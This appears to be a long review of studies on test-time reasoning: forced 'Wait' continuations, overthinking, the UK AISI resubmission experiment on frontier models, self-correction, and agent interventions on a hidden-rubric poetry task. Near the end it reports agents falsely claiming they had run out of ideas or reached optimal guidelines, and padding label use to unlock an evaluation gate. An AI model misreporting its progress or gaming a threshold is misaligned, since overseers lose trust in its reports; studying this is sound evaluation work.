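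School problems and competition problems may respond differently because models fail them in different ways. A second look is more likely to catch an arithmetic slip than to supply a missing idea. The 9,216-token limit on reasoning in these runs probably contributes too, because a model that reaches it before trying to stop never receives a "Wait". That would happen far more often on AIME than on GSM8K.

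Part of the learned token's apparent benefit came from formatting. The standard scoring program accepts only boxed answers, which the training had rewarded. Under that program, Qwen 1.5B scored 66.0% on GSM8K with no added token, 80.9% with the learned token and 62.9% with "Wait". When a second language model read the answers that the program could not find, the scores rose to 78.1%, 83.7% and 80.1%. The gain from the learned token shrank from 15 points to less than six, and "Wait" now improved the score instead of lowering it. Any study that scores forced continuations needs this check, since interrupting a model is likely to disturb how it presents its answer.

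Ringel and colleagues also inserted a plain instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again". On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen 1.5B's score by two points and left Qwen 7B's unchanged, while "Hmm" raised the scores by 1.4 and 2.4 points, respectively.

As reasoning is extended further, accuracy seems to rise at first and then decline. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* found this pattern on several models and benchmarks, using prompts such as "Wait" and "Let me rethink". It attributes the pattern to growing variety in the model's answers. More variety gives a model that keeps settling near a wrong answer a better chance of reaching the right one, but too much also leads it away from right answers it would have kept. *Thinking Long, but Short*, by Metel, Cui and colleagues, likewise describes accuracy loss and instability when models are pushed to reason for too long, and proposes a method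 that keeps accuracy steadier over a wide range of forced continuations. The best number of "Wait"s therefore has to be found for each model, and a tester who chooses it using the benchmark's own answers will overstate the gain.

### What the later reasoning is worth

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) examined what the last part of a model's ordinary reasoning contributes, rather than extending the reasoning past its stopping point. It tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, on 387 questions. Nearly all were GSM8K problems, selected so that the model would solve only about half of them.

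At every paragraph break, Vitenko's program made a temporary copy of the reasoning, closed it and asked for the answer. When four answers in a row agreed, the program treated the answer as settled. This typically happened after about 540 tokens. From exactly that text the run then branched:

| What happened after the answer settled | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The program returned the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
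| The program closed the reasoning and the model wrote a response | 49.4% | 0 |
| The model continued reasoning normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| The model continued with fewer self-checks | 53.0% | 588 |

Continuing the reasoning normally scored 3.9 points higher than closing it (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3). The gain was larger, 7.1 points, on questions where the settled answer was wrong. Since every branch shares the same earlier text, these gains are good evidence that reasoning after an apparently settled answer can still correct it.

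The first two rows differ by 9.9 points, although neither includes further reasoning. In the first, the model had to fill in the answer box immediately, while in the second it could write a normal response, which gave it room for some working. A tester who compared only the first and third rows would credit continued reasoning with 13.7 points, even though 9.9 of them appear once the model can write out a solution.

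The fourth row uses VERS itself, a technique that shortens reasoning by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state at paragraph breaks. This makes the next paragraph less likely to begin with a doubt such as "Wait". The model used a quarter of the tokens and scored about the same, although the interval runs from 3.2 points worse to 2.7 points better. Much of the later reasoning was probably unnecessary on these problems.

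In a separate analysis of 1,000 of the model's solutions to harder competition-style problems, Vitenko checked the model's current answer before and after each passage of doubt. 1.8% of these passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. The answer was already right before about 43% of the passages and stayed right in 97% of those cases, so roughly 1.3% of all passages turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the answer was wrong beforehand, it usually stayed wrong. On these figures, an additional self-check brings a very small net gain, which helps explain the small effect of a forced "Wait".

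Vitenko also reversed the technique to make the model doubt itself more, which extends the reasoning without inserting any text. On 400 questions, the mildest setting raised the number of doubting paragraphs per run from 28.7 to 53.2 and made the output 35% longer. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points (interval −3.5 to +2.3). At the strongest setting, the output more than tripled in length, 55% of runs hit the token limit, and accuracy fell by five points.

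Self-checks appear to matter more on harder problems. When VERS suppressed them on MATH500, accuracy did not change on the easiest of five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. On 128 competition problems, the same suppression lowered the 1.7B model's score by seven points. Some of that drop may have other causes, since the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its runs on these problems. However, a cruder method, which banned words such as "Wait" and "But" at the start of a paragraph, lowered the score by a similar amount, 6.5 points.

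### Right answers that the model abandons

A model that keeps reasoning can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They let a model finish its chain of thought, split the text into steps at the line breaks, and forced an answer after each step by adding a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer". They called a case harmful overthinking if the model's answer was right at some step but wrong at the end.

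Qwen3 scored 58.3% on AIME 2025 at its normal length. When the researchers stopped each run at its first correct answer, the model scored 91.7%. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 55.8% and 77.9%. A second model, InternS1, went from 38.9% to 72.2% on AIME 2025. The first correct answer often came early. For Qwen3 on AIME 2025, it came after about 30 steps on average, out of a full length of about 370.

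The higher figures are any-answer scores, because a run counts as right if any of its forced answers was right, and finding the first correct step requires the answer key. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, five independent blind guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3 had about 125 steps at which to guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that chance should matter most on multiple-choice questions, whereas on their image-based tests harmful overthinking was more common on questions with open answers (24% against 11%). That is evidence against pure guessing, particularly for AIME, but it does not show that the model's reasoning supported the correct answer when it first appeared. A forced answer may be just one of several candidates that the reasoning had not yet ruled out.

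A stopping rule that works without the answer key gives a better idea of what is achievable. The researchers tried one on models that reason about images, ending a run when the same answer had appeared several times in a row. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% when the rule required five matching answers, and to 63.2% when it required two. In Vitenko's experiment, closing the reasoning after four matching answers also lowered the score. At least with rules this simple, stopping early prevents models from correcting more wrong answers than it keeps them from abandoning right ones.

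In 4,842 abandoned answers on the image-based tests, the models had usually misread the picture or made a faulty inference. They seldom made arithmetic errors. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant calculations or snippets of code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. In its chains of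 thought, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting material. OpenAI's o3 was largely unaffected by the mathematics, and with the code it became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways, neither of which forced a model past its stopping point. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning in the prompt or settings. In the other, they sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The results of the two methods sometimes differed. On logic puzzles, asking Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning improved its accuracy, but its naturally longer responses were less accurate. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, a decline that did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

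Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but a response may still be long because it began badly. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled s1-32B's answers until each fell under a length limit, stricter limits likewise gave higher accuracy. In one case they examined, the shorter response went straight to the right approach while the longer one kept backtracking. The version in which the researchers chose the amount of reasoning is therefore the better guide to the effect of more reasoning, and it shows a mixture of gains, losses and no change. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. Their results show that extra reasoning can lower accuracy on questions built to distract, but give little reason to expect this on ordinary mathematics benchmarks.

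### Runs that end at a limit

The experiments so far used models that stopped by themselves or could have. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a medical model, adapted from the open model Gemma 4 31B, that often ran out of tokens. The paper tested it on 217 pairs of case descriptions in maternal and child health. The two cases in a pair look alike but differ in details that change the diagnosis, and the pair counts as correct only if the model gets both right.

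The model could reason for up to 3,000 tokens. In 94 of the 434 cases it produced no usable answer, nearly always because it had reached the limit. The researchers used the saved text to count how many answers had appeared by each length. Of the 133 cases without an answer at 1,000 tokens, 31 (23%) had one by 2,000. Of the 102 still unanswered, only 8 (8%) had one by 3,000. In another set of runs with a higher limit, 17 of 204 unanswered cases (8%) gained an answer between 3,000 and 4,096 tokens. Some of the answers gained with longer reasoning may have been wrong.

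A short continuation worked far better. The scaffold ended the reasoning and prompted the model for a diagnosis in a fixed format, allowing up to 512 more tokens. The model then answered every case it had left unanswered, and the share of pairs with both diagnoses right rose from 45.2% to 63.6%.

Most of these diagnoses were already in the reasoning. A program that searched for phrases such as "let's go with" found an explicit diagnosis in 75 of the 94 unfinished cases, and in 67 of those the continuation returned the same one. Using the program's diagnoses, with no further output from the model, brought the score to 59.4%. In many of the unfinished runs, the model had chosen a diagnosis and kept restating it. It selected the same diagnosis at least twice in the last 500 tokens in 35 of the 75 runs, compared with 15 of the 340 runs that finished. The continuation sometimes changed the result.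 In one case it correctly replaced juvenile arthritis with osteosarcoma, and in another it dropped a detail about the cause of a haemorrhage that the marking required.

The paper also compares this procedure with asking the model to answer directly, without reasoning, which scored 53.5%. Reasoning scores eight points lower than answering directly if unfinished runs count as wrong, and ten points higher if the scaffold prompts the model for the missing answers. Neither difference measures the effect of continuation, because the direct answers came from separate runs limited to 1,024 tokens, and the two procedures differ in reasoning, token budget and whether the model receives a second request.

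The rise from 45.2% to 63.6% is a cleaner comparison, since both scores use the same first 3,000 tokens. But it still reflects the combined effect of closing the reasoning, allowing more text and specifying a format. The scaffold also continued only the runs without a usable answer, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. The result supports asking for an answer when a run hits its limit, but it is not evidence that more reasoning would help the model.

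### From small open models to the strongest closed ones

These experiments are informative because open models let researchers control individual tokens. Vitenko could compare several continuations of the same text, and Ringel and colleagues could change one inserted token while keeping everything else the same. Outsiders cannot do either with a closed commercial model. The results show that reasoning past an apparently settled answer can be useful, that forcing a model to continue makes some correct answers wrong as well as correcting some wrong ones, and that the effect depends on the model, the test and the inserted word.

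The experiments on open models are a poor basis for predicting how large the effect is in the strongest models. s1-32B learned to reason by imitating 1,000 examples, with no reward for stopping at a good moment. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether budget forcing would work better on a model trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model might make better use of extra reasoning, but might also have less to gain because it already stops at a sensible point.

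The amounts of reasoning also differ greatly. s1-32B's scores leveled off at about 7,300 tokens, while the FrontierMath scaffold lets a model use 660,000 before it must give an answer. With the larger budget, a model can run code, test a conjecture on small cases and switch approaches, none of which it can do when "Wait" is added to a short written solution.

The best evidence across model sizes again comes from VERS. Suppressing self-checks on the 128 competition problems lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters by 7.0, 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points, respectively. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Checking evidently still helps as models grow. But this experiment removed checks the models would have made anyway, and a model that already checks its work well may gain nothing from being made to check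 it again.

A closed model also receives a continuation prompt only after it has finished its turn. Wu's tests through a commercial interface come closest to this situation, and the strongest model in those tests changed about one answer in a hundred. Whether such changes help depends on the model's repair and loss rates as well as its first-answer score. Testers cannot get either rate for a frontier model from small open models, so they have to measure both on the closed model itself.

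## The UK AI Security Institute experiment: asking frontier models for another attempt

Researchers began measuring repairs and losses on closed commercial models in 2023, and first found that models asked to review their answers often made them worse. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a much larger experiment on much stronger models and reported gains on all five of its main tests. The results differ partly because the models had improved, and partly because AISI's headline scores could not go down.

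### The early finding that review made answers worse

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. They then repeated the last two steps, without telling the model whether it was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. After two reviews, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and Meta's open model Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. When the researchers used the answer key to stop each run at the first right answer, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5 to 84.3%.

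GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and suggested that asking a model to review a good answer may itself lead the model to change it.

The wording of the request affected the score. Llama 2 scored 62.0% before any review. After one review, it scored 58.0% when the message only asked it to verify the answer and explain, and 43.5% when the message said that the answer might be correct or incorrect and asked it to identify any serious problems.

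None of these models had the long-reasoning training that became common after o1. A reasoning model usually checks its work several times before it answers, so it might be better at judging a finished answer, or it might have fewer mistakes left to find.

### How the 2026 experiment worked

McFadyen and colleagues published their study in June 2026. They wanted to know how far scores depend on the computation a tester allows, and repeated attempts were one of three ways they used to increase it, along with larger token budgets and compaction. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six ran at high reasoning effort on five main benchmarks:

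| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions without tools | 100 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves advanced mathematics problems, with Python | 12 | 10 million |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Carries out tasks at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Makes changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
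| HealthBench Hard | Responds to difficult health conversations | 100 | 10 million |

They also had existing results from two cybersecurity tests, which they used to study token budgets but not repeated attempts.

In a run on Humanity's Last Exam, the model receives a question, can reason for up to 16,000 tokens in a single call, and then submits an answer. In the no-feedback condition, the scaffold replies "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer is right or wrong. It then sends a continuation prompt asking the model to consider whether its approach is likely to be correct or another looks more promising. The model can improve its last answer or switch to another method before submitting again. The scaffold sends the same prompt after every later submission.

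In the feedback condition, the scaffold shows the model whether its submission is correct. If it is wrong, the model receives the same continuation prompt; otherwise the run ends. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the scaffold shows the model how many points it has earned. Each model attempted every task five times in each condition.

The continuation prompt includes some advice about how to search, because it raises the possibility of a different approach, which could help a model stuck on one idea. It contains no encouragement, such as praise, calls for effort or assurances that the problem can be solved.

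The scaffold replaced earlier text with a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, and accepted up to 999 submissions per run. To avoid paying for repeated answers, it ended the run if a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Running code between two submissions reset the count of consecutive submissions on most tests, but not on FrontierMath, because models often calculate for a long time between answers.

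### What larger token budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared success rates at their full token budget and at a budget typical of published tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. These averages combine the two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the gains were 8.3 and 11.4 points. The gains varied greatly between models, with a reported spread nearly as large as the averages.

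Scores on the other three benchmarks rose little, by 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Published evaluations on the two software benchmarks already allow millions of tokens, so there was less room to improve. AISI's shorter summary of this line of work, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks, but it measures from a starting point of 1 million tokens, well below the usual limit.

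A larger token budget gives a model more computation and more chances to answer. The published FrontierMath percentages make it possible to partly separate these two effects. Each condition had 360 runs, from 12 problems, six models and five attempts. Without feedback, 41 runs reached their first right answer after passing the usual limit of 1 million tokens. Only 19 successful runs, of any length, needed more than one submission, so at least 22 of the 41 were right on their first submission. Those runs account for at least 6 of the 11.4 points, and neither a second chance nor the continuation prompt, which the models had not yet seen, can explain them.

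A scaffold that required an answer at the old limit might have recovered some of those 22. Epoch AI's FrontierMath scaffold requires one at 660,000 tokens, but this experiment counted a run with no submission by 1 million tokens as a failure at that budget. The gain over Epoch AI's usual procedure could therefore be smaller than 11.7 points.

The same separation isn't possible for Humanity's Last Exam. With no tools and at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, the models probably gave most of their first answers well before 64,000 tokens, so the larger budget would mainly have allowed further submissions. The starting point is also a little low because McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, while published limits for this exam count only the tokens it writes.

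### What further submissions added

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of resubmission by comparing the share of runs that were right on the first submission with the share that were right on any submission. The gain from resubmission overlaps with the gain from larger budgets, so the two cannot be added together.

| Test | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
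|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time. Further submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback and 49.5% with it. Feedback probably helps this much because a model told that its answer is wrong has to try another, while a model told only that its answer has been saved tends to keep it. Many of the exam's answers are a number, a name or a short phrase, so a model that can rule out a dozen candidates one at a time may reach the right one without a much better argument for it. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but an open question can still have only a few plausible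 answers.

On FrontierMath, the gain was 19 runs out of 360 without feedback and 27 with it. A regression comparing the two conditions within each problem showed no clear effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded. Possible reasons are that a model that can run Python may already have found that its answer is wrong, that learning an answer to a hard problem is wrong seldom helps find the right one, and that 12 problems are too few to detect a modest effect.

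The HealthBench results show why the effect of resubmission has to be separated from the effect of the token budget. The score hardly changed between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, but further submissions added more than 12 points. The models submitted several short answers early in the run, and the rest of the budget made almost no difference.

Some of the gain on HealthBench may come from grading errors, however. GPT-4o-mini graded each response, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. It was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. These errors cancel in an average, but the resubmission analysis uses the best score in each run, which tends to be too high when scores are noisy.

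Marking was more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam. In a check of 2,374 submissions, GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so wrongly accepted answers cannot explain the gain. But it rejected 22 of 184 right answers, nearly all on a few questions. In the feedback condition, the scaffold's feedback would then have marked a right answer wrong, and the model could have gained credit later by rephrasing it. If GPT-4o-mini also rejected 12% of right first submissions, about three points of the 25.2-point gain could have come from rephrasing.

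### How the runs ended

Without feedback, 1.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam used up their budget of 5 million tokens, and the other 98.1% ended because the model repeated an answer. On FrontierMath, 5.8% of no-feedback runs used up the budget and 94.2% ended with a repeated answer. Running out was much more common on TerminalBench, where 34.5% of no-feedback runs used up the budget.

In the no-feedback condition, a model that repeated an answer was not necessarily stuck, because it had no way to declare that it had finished. Once it settled on an answer, right or wrong, it could only keep submitting it until the scaffold stopped the run or the tokens ran out. Repetition is more informative in the feedback condition, where a right answer ended the run at once. On FrontierMath, 64.7% of those runs ended with a right answer, 30.3% with a repeated one and 5.0% at the budget. On Humanity's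 Last Exam, the shares were 49.5%, 46.2% and 4.2%. In the large majority of failed runs, the model kept submitting equivalent answers even after being told they were wrong.

To keep such a model working, a tester would need a better prompt or a fresh start more than a larger budget. Ending the run after repetition can also cut off a model that would have changed its answer on the next attempt. McFadyen and colleagues list as a limitation that GPT-4o-mini may judge equivalence more strictly on some tests than on others.

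### Whether newer models gain less

Without feedback, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from further submissions on Humanity's Last Exam. The rank correlation between release date and gain was −0.47, where −1 would mean that every newer model gained less than every older one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models solve more questions on the first submission, which leaves fewer to correct. With feedback, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.07).

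Six models are too few to establish such a trend. If release date had no effect, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 27% of the time. The direction also varied across the other tests, with a no-feedback correlation of −0.28 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, +0.07 on SWE-Bench Pro and +0.33 on HealthBench.

Newer models seemed to make better use of long runs. On FrontierMath, the success rates of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those of the later models mostly kept rising towards 10 million tokens. A newer model may therefore gain less from being asked again but more from a larger token budget before its first answer. Giving every model the same small budget and a second attempt could help the older models more.

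### Continuing compared with starting again

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that split the same total budget, and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten found the answer. The figures combine runs with and without feedback.

On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs of up to 500,000 tokens solved 60.6% of the questions, compared with 41.7% for one run of up to 5 million. On FrontierMath, the difference was much smaller (65.3% against 62.5%), about a third of one problem. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Each short run on FrontierMath had only 1 million tokens, and many of the gains on the test came after the first million.

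The large difference on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that starting fresh lets a model find answers it would not reach by continuing, perhaps because it keeps returning to its earlier answers. But the two methods may not have used equal amounts of computation, even though their budgets were equal. Most single runs stopped after repeating an answer, with much of their 5 million tokens unused, while each of the ten separate runs could work until it began to repeat itself. Some of the advantage of separate runs may therefore come from using more tokens.

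The comparison also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among all those that ten runs submit. This is realistic for a proof that a computer can check. If an expert question has no checker, a user would need some rule for choosing, such as a majority vote, and McFadyen and colleagues did not test any such rule.

### What happens when only the final answer counts

The headline scores in the no-feedback condition have the same problem, because they count a run as correct if any of its answers was right. The 9.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore the share of runs that found a right answer after a wrong first submission. It does not subtract the runs that replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

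McFadyen and colleagues report in a footnote that success rates fell on most of the tests when they scored the no-feedback runs by the first or last submission alone. Rates fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good response with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working solution kept it. The SWE-Bench Pro result must refer to scoring by the last submission, since scoring only the first would remove the 12.7 points that later submissions added.

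On SWE-Bench Pro, then, asking for another attempt improved the answer a user would receive. The footnote gives no figures for the other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the improvement in the final answer can be at most 9.3 and 5.3 points, and could be zero or negative. McFadyen and colleagues add that their main results were unchanged under all three scoring rules. That may hold for how scores rise with the token budget, but it cannot hold for the gain from resubmission, which is zero by definition when only the first answer counts.

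The UK AI Security Institute also ran a small pilot in which a language model chose among the submissions. On some tests, this recovered much of the difference. A user could do the same with some extra computation.

Other studies from 2026 did count losses. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which McFadyen and colleagues had left out. Each model answered, criticised its own answer and then revised it, without feedback. The last column below shows the gain that they would have reported if either answer had counted:

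| Model | First answer right | Revised answer right | Change | Gain if either answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 12.5% | +3.0 | +9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | +2.5 | +11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | +6.5 | +15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | +7.0 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | +1.2 | +10.6 |

Final-answer scores rose by about 4 points on average, a third of the 12-point gain under any-answer scoring. Only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers, so it seems to have been close to answering afresh. The table shows how much any-answer scoring can overstate the benefit, though the ratio between the two gains may well be different for questions with open answers, where random changes rarely produce a right one.

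The same models did far better on logic problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, correcting wrong answers on 14.5% of the problems and spoiling right ones on 0.4%. This fits the result on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model can run its code before submitting. AISI also found that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, and expects weaker gains where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

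Repairs can outnumber losses in mathematics too. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), models answered mathematics questions a second time with an added cue to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 repairs and 23,500 losses. If the models had been solving each question afresh, repairs and losses would have been about equal, as they nearly were on crossword clues (5,380 repairs and 5,004 losses). The decline that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 is therefore not a general rule. However, comparing two passes cannot separate the effect of the cue from that of the extra reasoning.

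A test of newer models in October 2026 gave a less encouraging result. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 decisions from research projects run by AI agents. For each, a model had to choose between the agent's original plan and a version corrected by a senior researcher. The team then asked five frontier models to reconsider their choices twice, without saying whether they were right. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second.

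The first review produced 422 repairs and 302 losses. The models changed 28% of their wrong choices and 31% of their right ones, so the score rose because they had started with more wrong choices (about 1,510) than right ones (about 970). Sun and colleagues had selected decisions on which the models' responses varied, which makes changed answers more likely than on an ordinary test. Research decisions are quite different from mathematics problems, but the result shows that even recent models can change their answers without being more likely to change the wrong ones.

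### Twelve problems, one prompt and six models

The FrontierMath results are the least reliable part of AISI's experiment because they come from only the 12 public problems, so each problem is worth more than eight percentage points. The newer models may also have seen some of these problems during training, which would make the models look better at using long runs than they are.

The experiment cannot show whether the wording of the continuation prompt mattered, because McFadyen and colleagues used the same wording throughout. A bare "Continue" might have worked as well, or a message saying the problem was solvable might have worked better. Comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of feedback, but no runs received the extra tokens and submissions with a different message.

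No group had to treat its first submission as final. A model that expects further chances has less reason to check its work before submitting, so its first answers could be worse than in an ordinary test, which would make later submissions look more valuable. The limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call could also make later submissions look more valuable on Humanity's Last Exam. A second attempt gives the model another 16,000 tokens, so some of the gain may come from reasoning it would have done before its first answer under a higher limit.

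The main experiment covers models from two companies, both of which have since released stronger ones. Claude Mythos Preview appears only in the cybersecurity results, which all come from runs with feedback. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations in September 2026, but that test did not measure how the model responds to a request for another answer.

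GPT-6 Astra already solves almost every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so Humanity's Last Exam would be a better benchmark for repeating the experiment. The most useful repeat would score the final answer and publish how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones, because averages across six older models cannot show how much GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would gain.

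## Experiments on wording: does encouragement add anything?

Some mathematicians believe that encouraging a model improves its answers. AISI's experiment could not test this because it used only one, neutral prompt. Encouragement can mean asking a model for more effort or telling it that success is possible, and the two seem to work differently. Asking for more effort has barely changed scores on hard reasoning tests. On a different kind of task, telling a model that high scores were possible tripled its score, but the message also gave it useful information.

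### Learning a hidden judge's taste

That large effect comes from a poetry task introduced in Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*. An AI agent has to work out what kind of poem will score highly with a judge, a language model that uses a rubric hidden from the agent. Each rubric lists stylistic features worth points and draws on the style of a particular poet, such as Milton.

The agent writes guidelines for poems and decides how many poems to order. Another model writes the poems, and the judge scores each one, using up one label from a fixed budget. An agent could spend 50 labels on rhymed poems and 50 on unrhymed ones, keep whichever style scored higher, and then test something else. The rubric gives partial credit, so finding even one of its features raises the score. The agent then submits its best guidelines, and the researchers test them on new topics. On the scale they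 report, 0 matches a poem-writing model with no guidance and 1 matches one that can see the rubric.

In June 2026 the same group tested several ways to improve agents' performance, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in most runs, and the results are averages over several runs with each of five judges.

The researchers separate two ways an intervention could raise a run's score. It could increase propensity, which is how much of its budget an agent uses before it stops, or efficiency, which is how much the agent improves per label. Agents often had low propensity, and the larger their budget, the smaller the share they used.

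### Saying that a high score is possible

One message told the agent that it could learn the judge's taste from the scores. It also said that some set of guidelines would average close to the maximum, for example around 9, and that an agent scoring around 4 was still far from the best. With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding this message alone raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 0.133 to 0.412.

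The message also helped Opus 4.6. The researchers then combined it with advice on searching, such as trying very different hypotheses and running controlled comparisons, and used both in most of their later experiments. With 10,000 labels, agents given both messages finished with higher scores and used fewer labels than agents given neither. But they also used about 1.3 times as many tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from more computation.

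The message reads like encouragement, but it also gives the agent context for interpreting its scores. An agent averaging 4 otherwise cannot determine whether 4 is poor or close to the best possible. The information that 9 is achievable gives it a good reason to abandon its current approach and look for a better one.

The researchers also tried a long instruction to "really try", which explained what trying hard means but did not mention the task. It did not improve scores. They mention this experiment only briefly and note that a better version might work, but it is the closest they came to testing encouragement without information.

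### Telling the agent to work harder

In another intervention, each time the agent submitted, the scaffold saved the submission and replied, "Now work harder to explore what could make your submission better." The agent therefore could not end the run by submitting.

In 13 of the 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent ended by claiming that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. It kept replying to the messages but stopped ordering poems, with more than half its labels left on average. In one run, the agent wrote that it had "exhausted all productive avenues" after using 3,400 labels. In another, it described its guidelines as optimal when they averaged about 4.1. Other interventions reached higher scores with the same budget, so the agents were probably still far from the best possible score.

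Many runs in AISI's experiment ended similarly, with models submitting equivalent answers until the scaffold stopped them. A model can reply to a continuation prompt without doing any more useful work, so a tester who counts only prompts or replies could overestimate how much the model has continued.

The researchers also tried forcing agents to use their labels by telling them that the final evaluation would unlock only after they had used 95% of their budget. Agents then used nearly all their labels, but less efficiently, and learned little from the additional ones. Late in the run they ordered very large batches of poems from guidelines they had already tested, apparently just to reach the threshold.

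A minimum number of reasoning tokens could have a similar effect on a mathematics test. The model might fill the remaining budget by repeatedly checking the same calculation, and the tester would wrongly conclude that more reasoning does not help.

### Starting again with less text

Two interventions that changed the agent's context gave the best results with 10,000 labels. One was a handoff, in which the scaffold shut the agent down when it submitted and started a new one in the same workspace. The new agent received the saved guidelines, the previous agent's summary and all the earlier scores. The other was frequent compaction, which summarised the conversation every 40,000 tokens and kept only about the last 5,000 in full.

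| Intervention with 10,000 labels | Labels used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saying high scores are possible, plus search advice | Fewer than without it | Higher score |
| "Work harder" after each submission | Often less than half | Agents claimed they had run out of ideas |
| Gate at 95% of the budget | Nearly all | Little benefit from the extra labels |
| Handoff to a fresh agent | More | Among the highest scores |
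| Frequent compaction | More | Among the highest scores |

Combining the handoff with the two messages roughly doubled the score at every budget. The handoff also helped on its own, but it worked better with the messages.

Context changes helped even when agents were already using nearly all their labels. In one experiment with 1,000 labels, the researchers ran five agents in succession and told each that it had 200. These agents, and agents with frequent compaction, scored higher for the same number of labels, while using about 2.4 times as many tokens. Per token, they improved at about the same rate as agents that had only the messages, but they kept going for longer. By that measure, most of the gain came from more computation.

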